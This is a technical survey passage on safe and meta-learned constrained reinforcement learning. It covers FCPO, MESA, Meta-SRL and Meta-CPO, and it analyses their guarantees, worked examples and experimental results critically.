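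In the two-parameter example, the multiplier was 5.3 when the policy was 0.5 over the limit, so with σ = 10, FCPO would take the same step as CPO. At 1.5 over the limit, where CPO uses its recovery step, FCPO would choose (−0.87, 0.50). This would leave the policy 0.63 over the limit, slightly more than the 0.5 left after a recovery step, but it would lose only 0.6 in reward instead of 3. A larger σ would bring the step closer to pure recovery.

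The penalty has a sharp corner at the limit, which makes it awkward to optimise directly. Sun and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers to update the policy, the constraint slack and the multiplier separately. The policy update resembles PPO's and avoids CPO's second-derivative calculations.

FCPO's guarantees follow the same pattern as CPO's. An idealised version keeps the full penalty on policy change. It provably keeps a feasible policy feasible while improving its return, and never increases the excess of an infeasible one. As with CPO, the steps would be very small, so the practical algorithm uses a trust region instead. Its bound contains the same term as CPO's, $\sqrt{2\delta}\gamma\varepsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, plus any excess that the surrogate still predicts after the step. With the earlier numbers, the permitted excess is again at least about 140. FCPO addresses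 infeasible starts but does not reduce the theoretical problem of approximation error.

Sun and colleagues trained FCPO and four other algorithms for 10 million steps on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25. In tests of the trained policies, FCPO kept its average cost under the limit on six tasks, CPO on four, and the controller-based Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues on three. FCPO also had the highest reward on all eight tasks, including one where it scored 147 and CPO scored 39. CPO's figures for CarCircle, one of the tasks where it failed to meet the limit, match another algorithm's to the last digit. This looks like a copying error, so CPO may have met the limit on five tasks.

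FCPO failed on two tasks, moving a point and moving a car to a goal among obstacles, where its average costs were about 30 and 31. CPO also exceeded the limit on both, though by slightly less. FCPO's results varied a good deal even on tasks where it succeeded. On PointCircle its average cost was 13.7 with a standard deviation of 23, so some test results must have been well above 25.

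## 2021 to 2023: meta-learned starting points and average guarantees

Single-task methods start from whatever policy the user supplies. Between 2021 and 2023, two groups used data from related tasks to give the agent a better start. One meta-learned a predictor of danger and used an ordinary learner to train the policy. The other meta-learned CRPO's starting policy and learning rate, and proved bounds on how much this helps.

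### A meta-learned cost predictor

An agent needs examples of accidents to learn what causes them, but a safe agent should avoid them. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) takes most of its examples from stored data on other environments, which have the same unsafe states as the new environment but different dynamics. For example, a legged robot may have lost power in a different joint in each environment.

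Their method trains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the discounted probability of reaching an unsafe state after a given action. MAML first finds initial parameters from which a few gradient steps can fit the critic to data from any one environment. The method then takes those steps on a small dataset from the new environment. Finally, the agent learns its task there with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, while the critic estimates the risk of each proposed action. If that estimate is above a threshold, a separate recovery policy, trained to minimise risk, chooses the action instead.

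The inner loop here adjusts a predictor, not a policy, so it can run entirely on stored data. The task policy has no meta-learned starting point.

Luo and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains: two navigation tasks, a cart balancing a longer pole than any in training, and a "cheetah" and an "ant" with disabled joints. It reduced constraint violations in the new environment by up to half while learning the task about as well as earlier methods. The gain over a critic trained on all the environments together, without MAML, was largest for the cheetah and the ant. It was small in the navigation tasks, perhaps because a change in dynamics there barely alters which behaviour is safe.

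These counts leave out the accidents in the dataset from the new environment. A random policy collected 40,000 steps for the cheetah, of which about 2,400 were unsafe, and for the ant about 11,200 were unsafe. A quarter of the cheetah data worked nearly as well, but that would still include some 600 unsafe steps. A real robot would have to go through those accidents first. The method also does not guarantee a limit on the number of violations that follow.

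### Learning where to start and how far to step

Khattar and colleagues presented their framework at the 2023 ICLR machine-learning conference as the first theory of its kind for related CMDPs. They call the framework CMDP-within-online because it runs a CMDP algorithm inside an online-learning algorithm. They call the method Meta-SRL, short for meta-safe reinforcement learning. An online-learning algorithm makes a decision, observes the loss, and uses that loss to make the next decision. In Meta-SRL, each decision is a starting policy and a learning rate for the next task.

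Tasks arrive one at a time, and the theory has no separate meta-training phase in a simulator. Khattar and colleagues point out that the problem is much easier because the agent knows when a new task begins. If tasks can change without notice, learning a near-optimal policy can take exponentially many episodes in the worst case.

On task t, the program runs CRPO for M updates from the starting policy $\phi_t$, with learning rate $\alpha_t$, and CRPO returns a policy $\hat\pi_t$. If CRPO knows the exact value of every action, and no step has a reward or cost above 1, both the shortfall in reward and the excess in cost of $\hat\pi_t$ are at most

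$$\frac{2}{\alpha_t M}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\left[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\|\phi_t)\right]+\frac{4\,\alpha_t|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where $\pi_t^*$ is the best feasible policy for the task and $\nu_t^*$ is the distribution of states it visits. The first term measures how far CRPO has to travel from its starting policy. Larger steps and more of them reduce it. The second term is the price of large steps.

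The outer loop uses this bound as its loss function and adjusts $\phi$ and α to lower it. It uses only the policy that the inner loop returns, so unlike MAML, it does not differentiate through the inner loop or need a Hessian. It also puts the starting point close to the good policies themselves, which MAML does not require.

The program does not know $\pi_t^*$, even after the task, so it uses the returned policy in its place. It takes one or more gradient steps on

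$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat\nu_t}\left[D_{KL}(\hat\pi_t\|\phi)\right]$$

to obtain the next starting policy. Here $\hat\nu_t$ is an estimate of how often $\hat\pi_t$ visits each state. With finitely many states and actions, the starting policy that minimises the sum of these losses over past tasks is a weighted average of the returned policies. Suppose the policy from task A turns left at some junction and the policy from task B turns right, but A's policy comes to the junction nine times as often. The best start then turns left 90% of the time. An unweighted average would turn left half the time, giving equal weight to a policy that hardly ever goes there.

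Estimating $\hat\nu_t$ is difficult because the data for a task come from all the policies that CRPO ran, and $\hat\pi_t$ is only one of them. A standard correction weights each episode by the product, over all its steps, of the action's probability under $\hat\pi_t$ divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If each ratio is 1.1, the product over 100 steps is about 14,000, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Khattar and colleagues instead use DualDICE, a 2019 method that directly estimates how much more often each state and action occur together under $\hat\pi_t$ than in the pooled data. It works without information about which policies collected the data.

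The outer loop also learns the step size, using gradient descent on a second loss that has the same form as the bound above but with the step size as the variable. Ignoring estimation-error terms, the best step size is proportional to the square root of the measured distance between the starting policy and the returned policy. CRPO therefore takes larger steps on the next task when it has moved a long way on recent ones. The update rule is learned only in a narrow sense, because CRPO still determines the direction of every step.

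### How much similar tasks help

The benefit depends on whether one starting policy can be close to the best policies for all the tasks. Khattar and colleagues measure this by

$$D^{*2}=\min_{\phi}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\left[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\|\phi)\right]$$

They call it task similarity, although a smaller value means more similar tasks. It is zero if a single policy is optimal for all the tasks.

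A $D^{*2}$ of 0.04 means the tasks are very similar. If the best policy for each task always picks one particular action in each state, the best common start has to pick that action about 96% of the time. Or suppose two equally common tasks need the same action in most states and opposite actions in the rest. Where the tasks disagree, the best start picks each action half the time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. For $D^{*2}$ to be 0.04, the tasks can disagree on only about 6% of the steps that their best policies take.

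In the ideal case, the program learns the exact $\pi_t^*$ and $\nu_t^*$ after each task and knows $D^{*2}$ in advance. The average shortfall in reward and the average excess in cost over T tasks are then both at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^{*2}}$$

The proof averages the CRPO bound over tasks, then splits the distance from each start to the best policy into two parts. The first is the distance from the best fixed start, which averages to $D^{*2}$ by definition. The second is the extra distance from choosing each start before seeing the task. These losses have enough curvature for online gradient descent to keep the average of this second part to the order of log T/T. Setting the learning rate to balance the two terms of the CRPO bound gives the square roots.

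With $D^{*2}$ = 0.04 and constants omitted, the second square root is about 0.52 after 10 tasks, 0.29 after 100 and 0.22 after 1,000. It cannot fall below 0.2, so any further improvement requires more updates on each task.

For comparison, a starting policy that picks uniformly among four actions is at a distance of ln 4, or 1.39, from any policy that always picks one of them, and the square root of that distance is 1.18. Meta-learning from 100 tasks therefore divides the bound by about four. Achieving the same reduction without meta-learning would take 16 times as many updates. For two tasks that need opposite actions in every state, $D^{*2}$ is 0.69 and the floor is 0.83. If those two actions are the only ones available, meta-learning does no better than a uniformly random start.

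### The bound without perfect knowledge

In practice the program has only the returned policies and the DualDICE estimates. Khattar and colleagues prove a second bound for this case, of the order of

$$M^{-1/2}\,\sqrt{T^{-1/2}+\bar\epsilon+\hat D^{*2}}$$

where $\hat D^{*2}$ is the same measure computed from the returned policies and $\bar\epsilon$ is the average estimation error per task. The first term now falls more slowly. After 100 tasks it is 0.1, where log T/T was 0.046.

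The estimation error $\bar\epsilon$ matters more for fast adaptation. It is an average, so collecting more tasks does not reduce it. It depends on how close the returned policy is to the best one, and one part of it is of order $1/\sqrt M$, where $M$ is the number of updates per task. With ten updates and the constant set to 1, that part is 0.32, eight times the task-similarity term, and the square root is about 0.68, compared with 0.29 in the ideal case. Another part depends on an unspecified function of $1/\sqrt M$ that describes how reliably a near-optimal return implies a near-optimal policy. Khattar and colleagues show that such a function exists under mild conditions, which neural networks meet, but it could decrease very slowly as $M$ grows.

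$\hat D^{*2}$ can also be small when the tasks are not similar. If CRPO takes only a few small steps, the policies it returns all stay near the starting policy, and therefore near each other, even if the best policies for the tasks are very different. The bound accounts for this only through its error term.

Both bounds also assume exact action values. When Khattar and colleagues allow for estimated values, the bound gains terms of order $1/\sqrt M$ that don't depend on the starting policy or the number of tasks.

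Khattar and colleagues found a gap in the original proof for CRPO while working through this case. The policies on CRPO's list may exceed the cost limit by the tolerance, so they may earn more than the best feasible policy, in which case one step of the proof fails. Khattar and colleagues fixed the proof by assuming that the listed policies do not outperform the best feasible policy by too much on average. They say Xu and colleagues' guarantee needs the same assumption.

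Khattar and colleagues compare their full algorithm, which learns its learning rates, with a sequence of starting policies that can change over time. This comparison suits tasks that drift. If the best starting policy moves by 0.1 after each of 100 tasks, the total movement is about 10, but the sum of the squared movements is about 1, and their bound can use the smaller figure.

They state that learned learning rates improve the bound to the order of $1/(M^{3/4}\sqrt T)$ when estimation error is negligible. This faster rate is doubtful because the theorem behind it sums a penalty for large steps over all T tasks, but the derivation of the final rate counts that penalty only once. With the sum restored, the rate returns to $1/\sqrt M$ times a factor for how related the tasks are. This slower rate is also more plausible, because if each new task is left or right at random, the next one can't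 be predicted from any number of earlier tasks. Learned learning rates still have a practical advantage, because the user doesn't need to know in advance how similar the tasks are.

### Which policies the bound covers

The bounds limit only the signed average violation over tasks, not the violation on each task. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore list the method among those that satisfy constraints in expectation rather than uniformly across tasks.

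The proof also limits the excess cost on each individual task. CRPO returns only policies whose estimated cost is within a tolerance of the limit, so the excess is at most that tolerance plus any estimation error. However, the tolerance has to be at least as large as the CRPO bound for the task, which depends on how far the start is from a best policy that is still unknown. Unusual tasks, for which the agent is least prepared, need a larger tolerance and so have a weaker guarantee. Suppose the start is exactly right for three tasks and at a distance of 0.16 from the best policy for a fourth, for an average of 0.04. With the learning rate tuned to that average, the fourth task needs a tolerance 2.5 times the mean across the four tasks.

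As with CRPO on a single task, the bound covers only $\hat\pi_t$, not the other policies the agent runs along the way. Since the framework has no separate training phase, the agent can exceed the limit on every task in the sequence, including the first, before the program has learned anything.

The guarantee does not cover the starting policy either, and the loss used to choose that policy has no cost term. Averaging safe policies can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a robot has to pass a square with a hole on its right in task A and on its left in task B. The policy learned on each task steps away from the hole and has a cost of 0. If both policies visit the square equally often, the averaged starting policy goes left or right with equal probability and falls in half the time on either task. With a cost of 1 per fall and a limit of 0.3, which Khattar and colleagues use in one of their experiments,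 the starting policy violates the constraint on both tasks.

A small $D^{*2}$ makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A starting policy that picks the right action 96% of the time still makes about four mistakes in 100 steps, and one may be enough to cause a crash.

The theory also requires the starting policy to give every action some minimum probability in every state. Otherwise the best policy might use an action that the starting policy never takes, and the KL divergence between them would be infinite. The requirement helps exploration, but it means the agent begins each task with some chance of taking even the most dangerous action.

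*All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning (2025)* addresses this problem in the same online setting. It masks the learned policy to reduce the probability of unsafe actions to a sufficiently small value. It also treats choosing the next starting point as a reinforcement learning problem, with tasks as the states and starting parameters as the actions. Khattar and colleagues leave a version with zero constraint violation to future work.

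Finally, the guarantee applies to tabular softmax policies, which have a separate parameter for every combination of state and action. Even for these policies, it is too loose to certify a policy after a few updates, so the theory is more useful for explaining what makes a starting point good than for limiting harm. For a grid of 16 squares with four actions, γ = 0.9, $D^{*2}$ = 0.04 and an unlimited number of earlier tasks, Khattar and colleagues' formula for the ideal case allows an average excess of about 50 after eight updates. Putting their learning rate directly into the CRPO bound gives about 100. Both figures are far above the largest possible discounted cost, which is 10.

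### Experiments with Meta-SRL

Khattar and colleagues tested Meta-SRL on four simulated problems, each with one set of similar tasks and one set of less similar tasks. The theory assumes a finite set of states, which only the first problem has. Each observation in the humanoid problem, for example, contains 376 numbers.

| Problem | Earlier tasks | What has a cost | Similar tasks | Less similar tasks |
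|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid | 10 | Falling into a hole | Grids differ from the first by one square | Each square is safe with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Acrobot, a two-link arm | 50 | Swinging either link in a prohibited direction | Noise of variance 0.1 in masses and centres of gravity | Noise of variance 0.3 |
| Half-Cheetah, a planar runner | 100 | Holding the head away from a set height | Target speeds of 0.35 to 0.65 m/s | Target speeds of 0 to 1 m/s |
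| Humanoid | 250 | Holding the arms away from set angles | Directions within 45° of straight ahead | The same range |

The identical ranges for the humanoid are probably a printing error, but they make it impossible to tell how the two versions differ.

All the baselines also used CRPO but started it from different policies. One started from random parameters and another from the policy learned on a single earlier task. A third started from a plain average of policies that CRPO had learned from random starts. The fourth, Follow the Average Leader, averaged the learned policies as the tasks arrived. Adaptation took only eight updates on Frozen Lake, five on Acrobot and about ten on the cheetah and the humanoid. Khattar and colleagues present the results as learning curves and give no table of final values.

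When the tasks were less similar, Meta-SRL reached high rewards and low violations sooner than the baselines on Frozen Lake and Acrobot. On Acrobot and Half-Cheetah, the policy from a single earlier task also earned high rewards but did not satisfy the constraints within the available updates. On the less similar humanoid tasks, that policy satisfied the constraint but did not learn to earn reward. Plain averaging did badly in most cases. Khattar and colleagues suggest that parameters learned on different tasks vary so much that they interfere with one another when averaged.

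When tasks were similar, Meta-SRL had much less of an advantage. Starting from the policy for a single earlier task worked about as well on Frozen Lake, Acrobot and Half-Cheetah, and so did Follow the Average Leader on the first two. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts good results from Meta-SRL on similar tasks but does not predict that simpler starting points will do worse. If tasks are nearly identical, a policy that solves one of them is close to the best starting point.

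The comparison does not show which part of Meta-SRL caused the gains. Follow the Average Leader lacks both the weighting by visited states and the learned learning rates, and Khattar and colleagues did not test either separately. They also did not compare Meta-SRL with MAML.

The cost measurements on Frozen Lake are rough as well. Each update used five episodes, and an episode can have at most one fall, so the measured cost is always a multiple of 0.2. A policy that falls in half of its episodes has a true cost of 0.5, well above the limit of 0.3, but about 19% of the time it will fall no more than once in five episodes and appear to meet the limit. Averaging over ten runs, as Khattar and colleagues do, makes the curves more reliable but doesn't help the agent during any one run.

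Later work has compared against Meta-SRL, and Xu and Zhu include a related baseline called Meta-CRPO. Li and colleagues left Meta-SRL and two later optimisation-based methods out of their comparison on two Half-Cheetah benchmarks because they could not get satisfactory performance from any of them within their interaction budget. They suggest that the methods may need too much data. Their benchmarks used different tasks and limited the cheetah's speed at every step, so this was not an attempt to reproduce the 2023 results.

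## Late 2023: Meta-CPO and differentiating through a trust-region step

Meta-CPO, which Cho and Sun released in December 2023 and presented at AAAI in 2024, differentiates through its inner loop as MAML does. Its inner loop takes CPO steps, whereas MAML's has no cost limit. The outer loop therefore calculates how a different starting policy would have changed the policies that the inner loop returns. Meta-SRL moves its starting policy toward the policies its own inner loop returns, without this calculation.

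Differentiating through a CPO step is harder than through a gradient step. The result depends on the starting parameters through the reward gradient, the cost gradient and the current cost, and on which limits bind. Cho and Sun suggest that this difficulty partly explains why researchers had studied constrained meta-learning less than the unconstrained kind.

### One round of meta-training

In the experiments, each round of meta-training samples five tasks. For task i, the program copies the meta-policy's parameters, so that $\phi_i^0=\theta$, and then updates the copy K = 5 times. Before each update, it runs the current policy on the task and estimates the reward gradient g, the cost gradient b and the excess cost c. It then takes a CPO step within a trust region of size δ, using the same recovery step and line search as the single-task version. After five updates, $\phi_i^K$ is the adapted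 policy. In each round, the program therefore collects 25 batches of episodes and solves 25 trust-region problems before it updates θ.

The outer loop aims to maximise the average return of the adapted policies while keeping their average cost within the limit:

$$\max_\theta\ F(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}J_{R,i}(\phi_i^K)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(J_{C,i}(\phi_i^K)-d_i\right)\le 0$$

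Cho and Sun write both averages in terms of advantages instead of returns and costs. The cost limit then appears only in the outer update's offset $c_\theta$, which is presumably the average excess over that limit.

To find out how θ affects F, the program applies the chain rule across all the updates:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{\partial\phi_i^1}{\partial\phi_i^0}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial\phi_i^2}{\partial\phi_i^1}\right)^{\!\top}\cdots\left(\frac{\partial\phi_i^K}{\partial\phi_i^{K-1}}\right)^{\!\top}g_i(\phi_i^K)$$

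Each factor is a matrix describing how the policy parameters after one CPO step change with the parameters before it. The program starts with the rightmost term, the reward gradient at the adapted policy, and multiplies it by one factor at a time, working back to the meta-policy. A single MAML step would give only one factor, $I+\alpha\nabla^2J_i(\theta)$. The same calculation with cost gradients gives $dG/d\theta$.

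The outer update is itself a CPO step:

$$\theta'=\arg\max_{\theta'}\left(\frac{dF}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}(\theta'-\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_\theta+\left(\frac{dG}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}(\theta'-\theta)\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\|\theta'-\theta\|_H^2\le\delta_\theta$$

Here $\|v\|_H^2$ is short for $v^{\top}Hv$. The outer step has its own trust region, recovery step and line search. On a new task, the agent runs only the inner loop.

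### Derivatives from the optimality conditions

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) uses a small optimisation problem as one layer of a neural network. It computes the layer's gradients by differentiating the equations that the solution satisfies. This avoids recording every operation the solver performs and applying the chain rule to the whole record. Such a record can be long, and solvers for constrained problems often use projections that are awkward to differentiate.

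These equations are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Let x be the step $\phi_i^{k+1}-\phi_i^k$, ν the multiplier on cost and λ the multiplier on the trust region. With ordinary Euclidean distance in place of the KL metric, so that H is the identity matrix, the conditions for a CPO step include

$$g-\nu b-\lambda x=0,\qquad \nu\,(c+b^{\top}x)=0,\qquad \lambda\left(\tfrac12\|x\|^2-\delta\right)=0$$

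Both multipliers must be at least zero, and x must stay within both limits. In the first equation, the terms for the two limits cancel the reward gradient. The other two equations require each multiplier to be zero unless its limit binds.

If g, b and c change slightly, then x, ν and λ have to change so that the equations still hold. Differentiating them gives

$$\begin{aligned}\lambda\,dx+b\,d\nu+x\,d\lambda&=dg-\nu\,db\\ \nu\,b^{\top}dx+(c+b^{\top}x)\,d\nu&=-\nu\,(dc+x^{\top}db)\\ \lambda\,x^{\top}dx+\left(\tfrac12\|x\|^2-\delta\right)d\lambda&=0\end{aligned}$$

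The solver has already found x, ν and λ, so these are linear equations in the unknown changes dx, dν and dλ. For the quadratic problems that Amos and Kolter studied, the solver has already factorised nearly the same matrix to find the solution, so computing the derivatives takes almost no extra computation.

Moving the start of the step changes g, b and c. The cost gradient directly gives the change in expected cost, while the changes in the two gradients depend on the second derivatives of the return and the expected cost. Meta-CPO therefore still needs the kind of second-order information that makes MAML computationally demanding, and adds the effect of the limits to it.

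### A step with one parameter

Suppose a policy has a single parameter. The reward gradient is 3, so the agent should increase the parameter as far as the constraints allow. The trust region allows a step of at most 0.5 in either direction. The policy's expected cost is 9 and the limit is 10. The cost rises by 4 for each unit of the parameter, so a step x has to satisfy 9 + 4x ≤ 10. The best step is therefore 0.25, half of what the trust region allows.

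Since the trust region does not bind, λ = 0 and ν = 3/4. The second of the differentiated equations becomes

$$dx=-\frac{dc+x\,db}{b}$$

Raising the starting cost by 0.4, to 9.4, therefore reduces the step from 0.25 to 0.15. The reward gradient no longer appears in the formula. If it doubled to 6 at the original starting cost, ν would double to 1.5 and the step would still be 0.25, whereas a MAML step would double in length. In a policy with many parameters, the direction of the reward gradient matters, but its size still does not.

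The table shows the step for other starting costs. The last column assumes that the cost slope stays at 4.

| Starting cost | Step | Predicted cost afterwards | What binds | Movement of the end point if the start moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.5 | 9 | Trust region | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 10 | Cost limit | 0 |
| 11 | −0.25 | 10 | Cost limit | 0 |
| 13 | −0.5 (recovery) | 11 | Trust region | 0.1 |

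When the cost limit binds, the step's end point does not depend on its start. Moving the start by 0.1 raises its cost by 0.4, which shortens the step by 0.1, so the agent arrives at the same point. A first-order variant would replace each factor in the chain rule with the identity matrix, which assumes that the end point always moves with the start. This assumption is correct for starting costs of 7 and 13 but wrong for 9 and 11, where the agent is close to its cost limit. Exact derivatives are useful mainly in those last two cases.

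At a starting cost of exactly 8, both limits allow a step of 0.5. A slightly higher cost would shorten the step and a slightly lower one would leave it unchanged, so the step has no derivative there. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) lists conditions that rule out such corners, including that no limit is on the verge of binding. For strictly convex quadratic problems, Amos and Kolter proved that the corners have measure zero, so a random problem almost never falls on one.

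Corners can still cause errors when the program estimates costs. If the true cost is 8.2 but a batch of episodes gives an estimate of 7.8, the program calculates that the starting cost has no effect on the step, when each extra unit of cost actually shortens the step by 0.25.

### Why the KL metric had to go

Cho and Sun explain the derivatives with OptNet's equations, which apply to problems with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The CPO problem has a linear objective and one quadratic constraint, the trust region. They therefore use software that Agrawal, Amos and colleagues built for a broad class of convex problems in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019).

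The software translates a problem into a cone program, a standard form with a linear objective in which certain combinations of the variables must lie in a cone. For the trust region, the cone is the set of pairs of a number and a vector in which the number is at least the vector's length. Translating the problem into this form and translating the solution back are both affine operations (multiplication by a fixed matrix plus a constant), so they are easy to differentiate. Only the solver requires the implicit method. At a corner, where the derivative does not exist, the software returns a least-squares approximation.

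Using the library makes the KL metric hard to keep. Cho and Sun say that the library does not allow the matrix-vector products that let CPO avoid writing out H, which would have up to about six million entries for their policy network. Agrawal and colleagues' method also does not accept a quadratic expression whose matrix changes from one problem to the next, so the user has to supply the matrix's square root. Meta-CPO would need a new square root for every local step and would have to differentiate through it.

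Cho and Sun replaced the KL metric with Euclidean distance between parameters. The trust region then limits how far the parameters move rather than how much the policy's behaviour changes, and the same change in parameters can alter behaviour slightly or drastically. Suppose a robot draws its action from a normal distribution, and an update moves the mean by 0.1. If the standard deviation is 1, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is 0.005, half the limit that Achiam and colleagues used in 2017. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the divergence is 0.5, or 50 times that limit. Policies usually become less random as they learn, so a fixed Euclidean radius tends to allow larger changes in behaviour later in training.

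The substitution also removes the basis for CPO's limit on excess cost, which depends on the KL divergence of each step. Cho and Sun acknowledge that the substitution can compromise the guarantee of steady improvement. They respond by taking several local steps on each task, which they argue makes the local policy better than the meta-policy under what they call a mild assumption. Taking several steps may well help on average, but it does not limit how far any one step changes the policy.

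The line search offers better protection, because it can measure the KL divergence of a proposed step without forming H. If it still does so after the substitution, it would catch the largest changes in behaviour. But the derivative formula covers only the convex problem, so when the line search halves a step, the outer gradient is still computed for the full step.

The software also limits the size of the policy. Cho and Sun used networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, or roughly 1,500 to 2,500 parameters, compared with more than 10,000 in the MAML experiments. They say that layers of 64 and 32 units are feasible but need more computation, and that the restriction to small policies makes performance unstable on high-dimensional tasks and under external disturbances. Amos and Kolter reported a similar limit in 2017. Their solver's running time grows with the cube of the number of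 variables, and they put the practical maximum at under 1,000 variables.

### Tests on larger circles and more hazards

Cho and Sun tested Meta-CPO in three environments built on Safety Gym and its successor. They drew each task's layout at random from the ranges in the table. The distance to the walls is the circle's radius multiplied by the wall scale. The robot can cross the walls, but it incurs a cost when it does.

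| Environment | What earns reward | What has a cost | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Running in a circle | Leaving the area between the walls | Radius 1.0 to 1.5, wall scale 0.65 to 0.75 | Radius 2.0 to 2.5, wall scale 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Driving in a circle | Leaving the area or entering a hazard | Radius 0.7 to 1.0, 3 to 7 hazards | Radius 1.2 to 1.5, 7 to 12 hazards |
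| Point-Button | Touching the goal button | Touching another button or entering a hazard | 3 to 6 buttons and as many hazards, placement range 1.75 to 2.0 | 6 to 10 buttons and as many hazards, placement range 2.5 to 3.0 |

The test ranges lie outside the training ranges and at most touch them at one end. This is a harder test than most meta-learning theory covers, and Cho and Sun's project page claims safety only for new tasks from the training distribution. The shift is more severe in some environments than in others. In Point-Circle, the circle gets larger and the safe strip gets narrower relative to it, so a policy that scaled up its old path would leave the strip more often. Point-Button has more objects in testing, but they are spread over about twice the area, so at the middle of each range the density of buttons and hazards is about a sixth lower than in training.

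The comparison included Meta-TRPO, which uses meta-learning without a cost limit, and CPO and TRPO without meta-learning. Cho and Sun ran every method with three random seeds and plotted learning curves with standard errors, but did not include a table of final values.

TRPO, which ignores cost, reached high returns but exceeded the cost limits by a wide margin. CPO was unstable on the test tasks. According to Cho and Sun, meta-learning did better than ordinary training in both phases, and Meta-CPO learned the new tasks quickly while meeting the cost limits. In Car-Circle-Hazard, they also lowered the cost limit from 10 in training to 5 in testing. Meta-CPO adapted to the lower limit, while the other three methods were unstable or failed to meet it.

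Meta-CPO can handle a new limit without retraining because the limit is an input to the inner loop. Lowering it from 10 to 5 adds 5 to the excess c, and the next CPO step adjusts the policy accordingly. But in the one-parameter example, the trust region allows the cost to fall by only 2 per step, so a policy with a cost of 9 would need two steps to reach 5. The agent would have to run policies with costs of 9 and 7 first.

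These comparisons support combining meta-learning with a cost limit. They do not show whether differentiating through the CPO step was worth the added complexity, because Cho and Sun included no first-order version of Meta-CPO and no version without the outer cost constraint. A first-order version would need much less computation. It also would not need the convex-optimisation library, so it could have kept the KL metric and used larger networks. The use of only three seeds and the lack of final figures also make it hard to judge how large or reliable the differences are.

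The notes to the code, *Meta-Constrained Policy Optimization (Meta-CPO) for Safe and Fast Adaptation for Nonstationary Domains*, describe a fixed environment for measuring performance during training, separate from the randomised one that generates the training tasks. If the training curves come from this fixed environment, they show progress on only one layout, so the test curves are better evidence of adaptation.

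### Does every outer update improve the meta-policy?

Cho and Sun argue that Meta-CPO never makes the meta-policy worse. They start from the fact that a sufficiently small trust-region step raises the return on its own task, so the average return of the local policies rises as well. Then they assume that the local updates stay inside the meta-policy's trust region. In that case, they conclude, the next meta-policy is at least as good as the local policies are on average:

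$$J(\theta_{n+1})\ \ge\ \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}J_i(\phi_i^{k+1})$$

From this it would follow that the meta-policy's return rises by at least the average local gain.

The inequality fails when tasks conflict. In the toy case from the start of the report, the goals are at 1 and −1, and the return is minus half the squared distance to the goal. The meta-policy at 0 has a return of −0.5 on both tasks. After one gradient step, the local policies are at 0.5 and −0.5, and each has a return of −0.125 on its own task, a gain of 0.375. An outer trust region of radius 0.5 contains both local policies, so the assumption holds. But no single position has an average return above −0.5, so the meta-policy cannot improve. The argument works for a single task, or for tasks that all benefit from the same update.

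The assumption about the trust region may not hold either. The inner limit δ applies to the squared distance from the previous local policy, so the distance from the meta-policy can grow with every step. Five full steps in the same direction reach a squared distance of 25δ from the meta-policy, and the outer limit would have to be at least 25 times the inner one to contain them. Cho and Sun take several local steps to make up for the Euclidean metric, but those steps also make this assumption harder to satisfy.

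It is also unclear why the meta-policy's own return should rise, because the outer loop maximises F, the return after adaptation. The claim makes more sense if J(θ) in the argument stands for the return after adaptation, but the proof would then need a different error bound. CPO's bound compares two nearby policies on one task, so it does not cover how changing θ affects the policy five updates later.

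Even on one task, only the idealised version of CPO guarantees steady improvement. For the practical version, Achiam and colleagues prove only a limit on how much a step can lower the return. This limit has the same form as their loose bound on excess cost.

Cho and Sun cite Meta-CPO's steady learning curves as support for their argument. The curves are evidence that the method works on these tasks, but the tasks are probably a favourable case because most of them need similar updates. Learning to drive in a circle of one size, for example, is likely to help with a circle of another size.

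### Costs before the last update

Cho and Sun extend the same argument to cost, and it has the same gap. The outer constraint G covers only the adapted policies, so starting at 0 in the toy case would satisfy it, even though the cost there is twice the limit.

The one-parameter example shows that the outer constraint may not make the policies that the agent runs before the last update feasible. Suppose the meta-policy has a cost of 19 on some task with a limit of 10. Each recovery step lowers the cost by 2, so the five policies that collect data have costs of 19, 17, 15, 13 and 11. The fifth update then lands exactly on the limit. The outer constraint is satisfied because the adapted policy is feasible, even though all five policies that collected data were infeasible.

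The gradient of the outer constraint also does not push the meta-policy toward lower cost. The cost limit binds in the last step, so the adapted policy ends in the same place after any small change to the starting policy, and this task contributes nothing to $dG/d\theta$. The constraint begins to push the meta-policy's cost down only when the starting cost is above 20 and five steps are too few to reach the limit. Meta-CPO therefore trains the meta-policy to be within five steps of a feasible policy, which is a much weaker condition than being feasible. With a real policy the cost slope varies, so the gradient would not vanish entirely, but it would not consistently make the meta-policy safer.

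Averaging across tasks weakens the outer constraint further. Cho and Sun describe the outer step as finding the intersection of the tasks' safe sets, but their formula has a single inequality for the average. The average can therefore meet the limit even when one adapted policy is unsafe, if its task starts too far above the limit for five updates to correct and the other tasks are far enough below it to compensate. CPO accepts several cost limits at once, so the outer step could have used one for each sampled task, though the optimization problem would have been larger.

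Ni and Kamgarpour credit Meta-CPO with a guarantee that the adapted policy satisfies the constraints of the test task, but note that it does not address safe exploration during testing. They overstate the guarantee, because CPO's bound on excess cost no longer applies without the KL metric. The experiments support the safety of the adapted policy better than the theory does.

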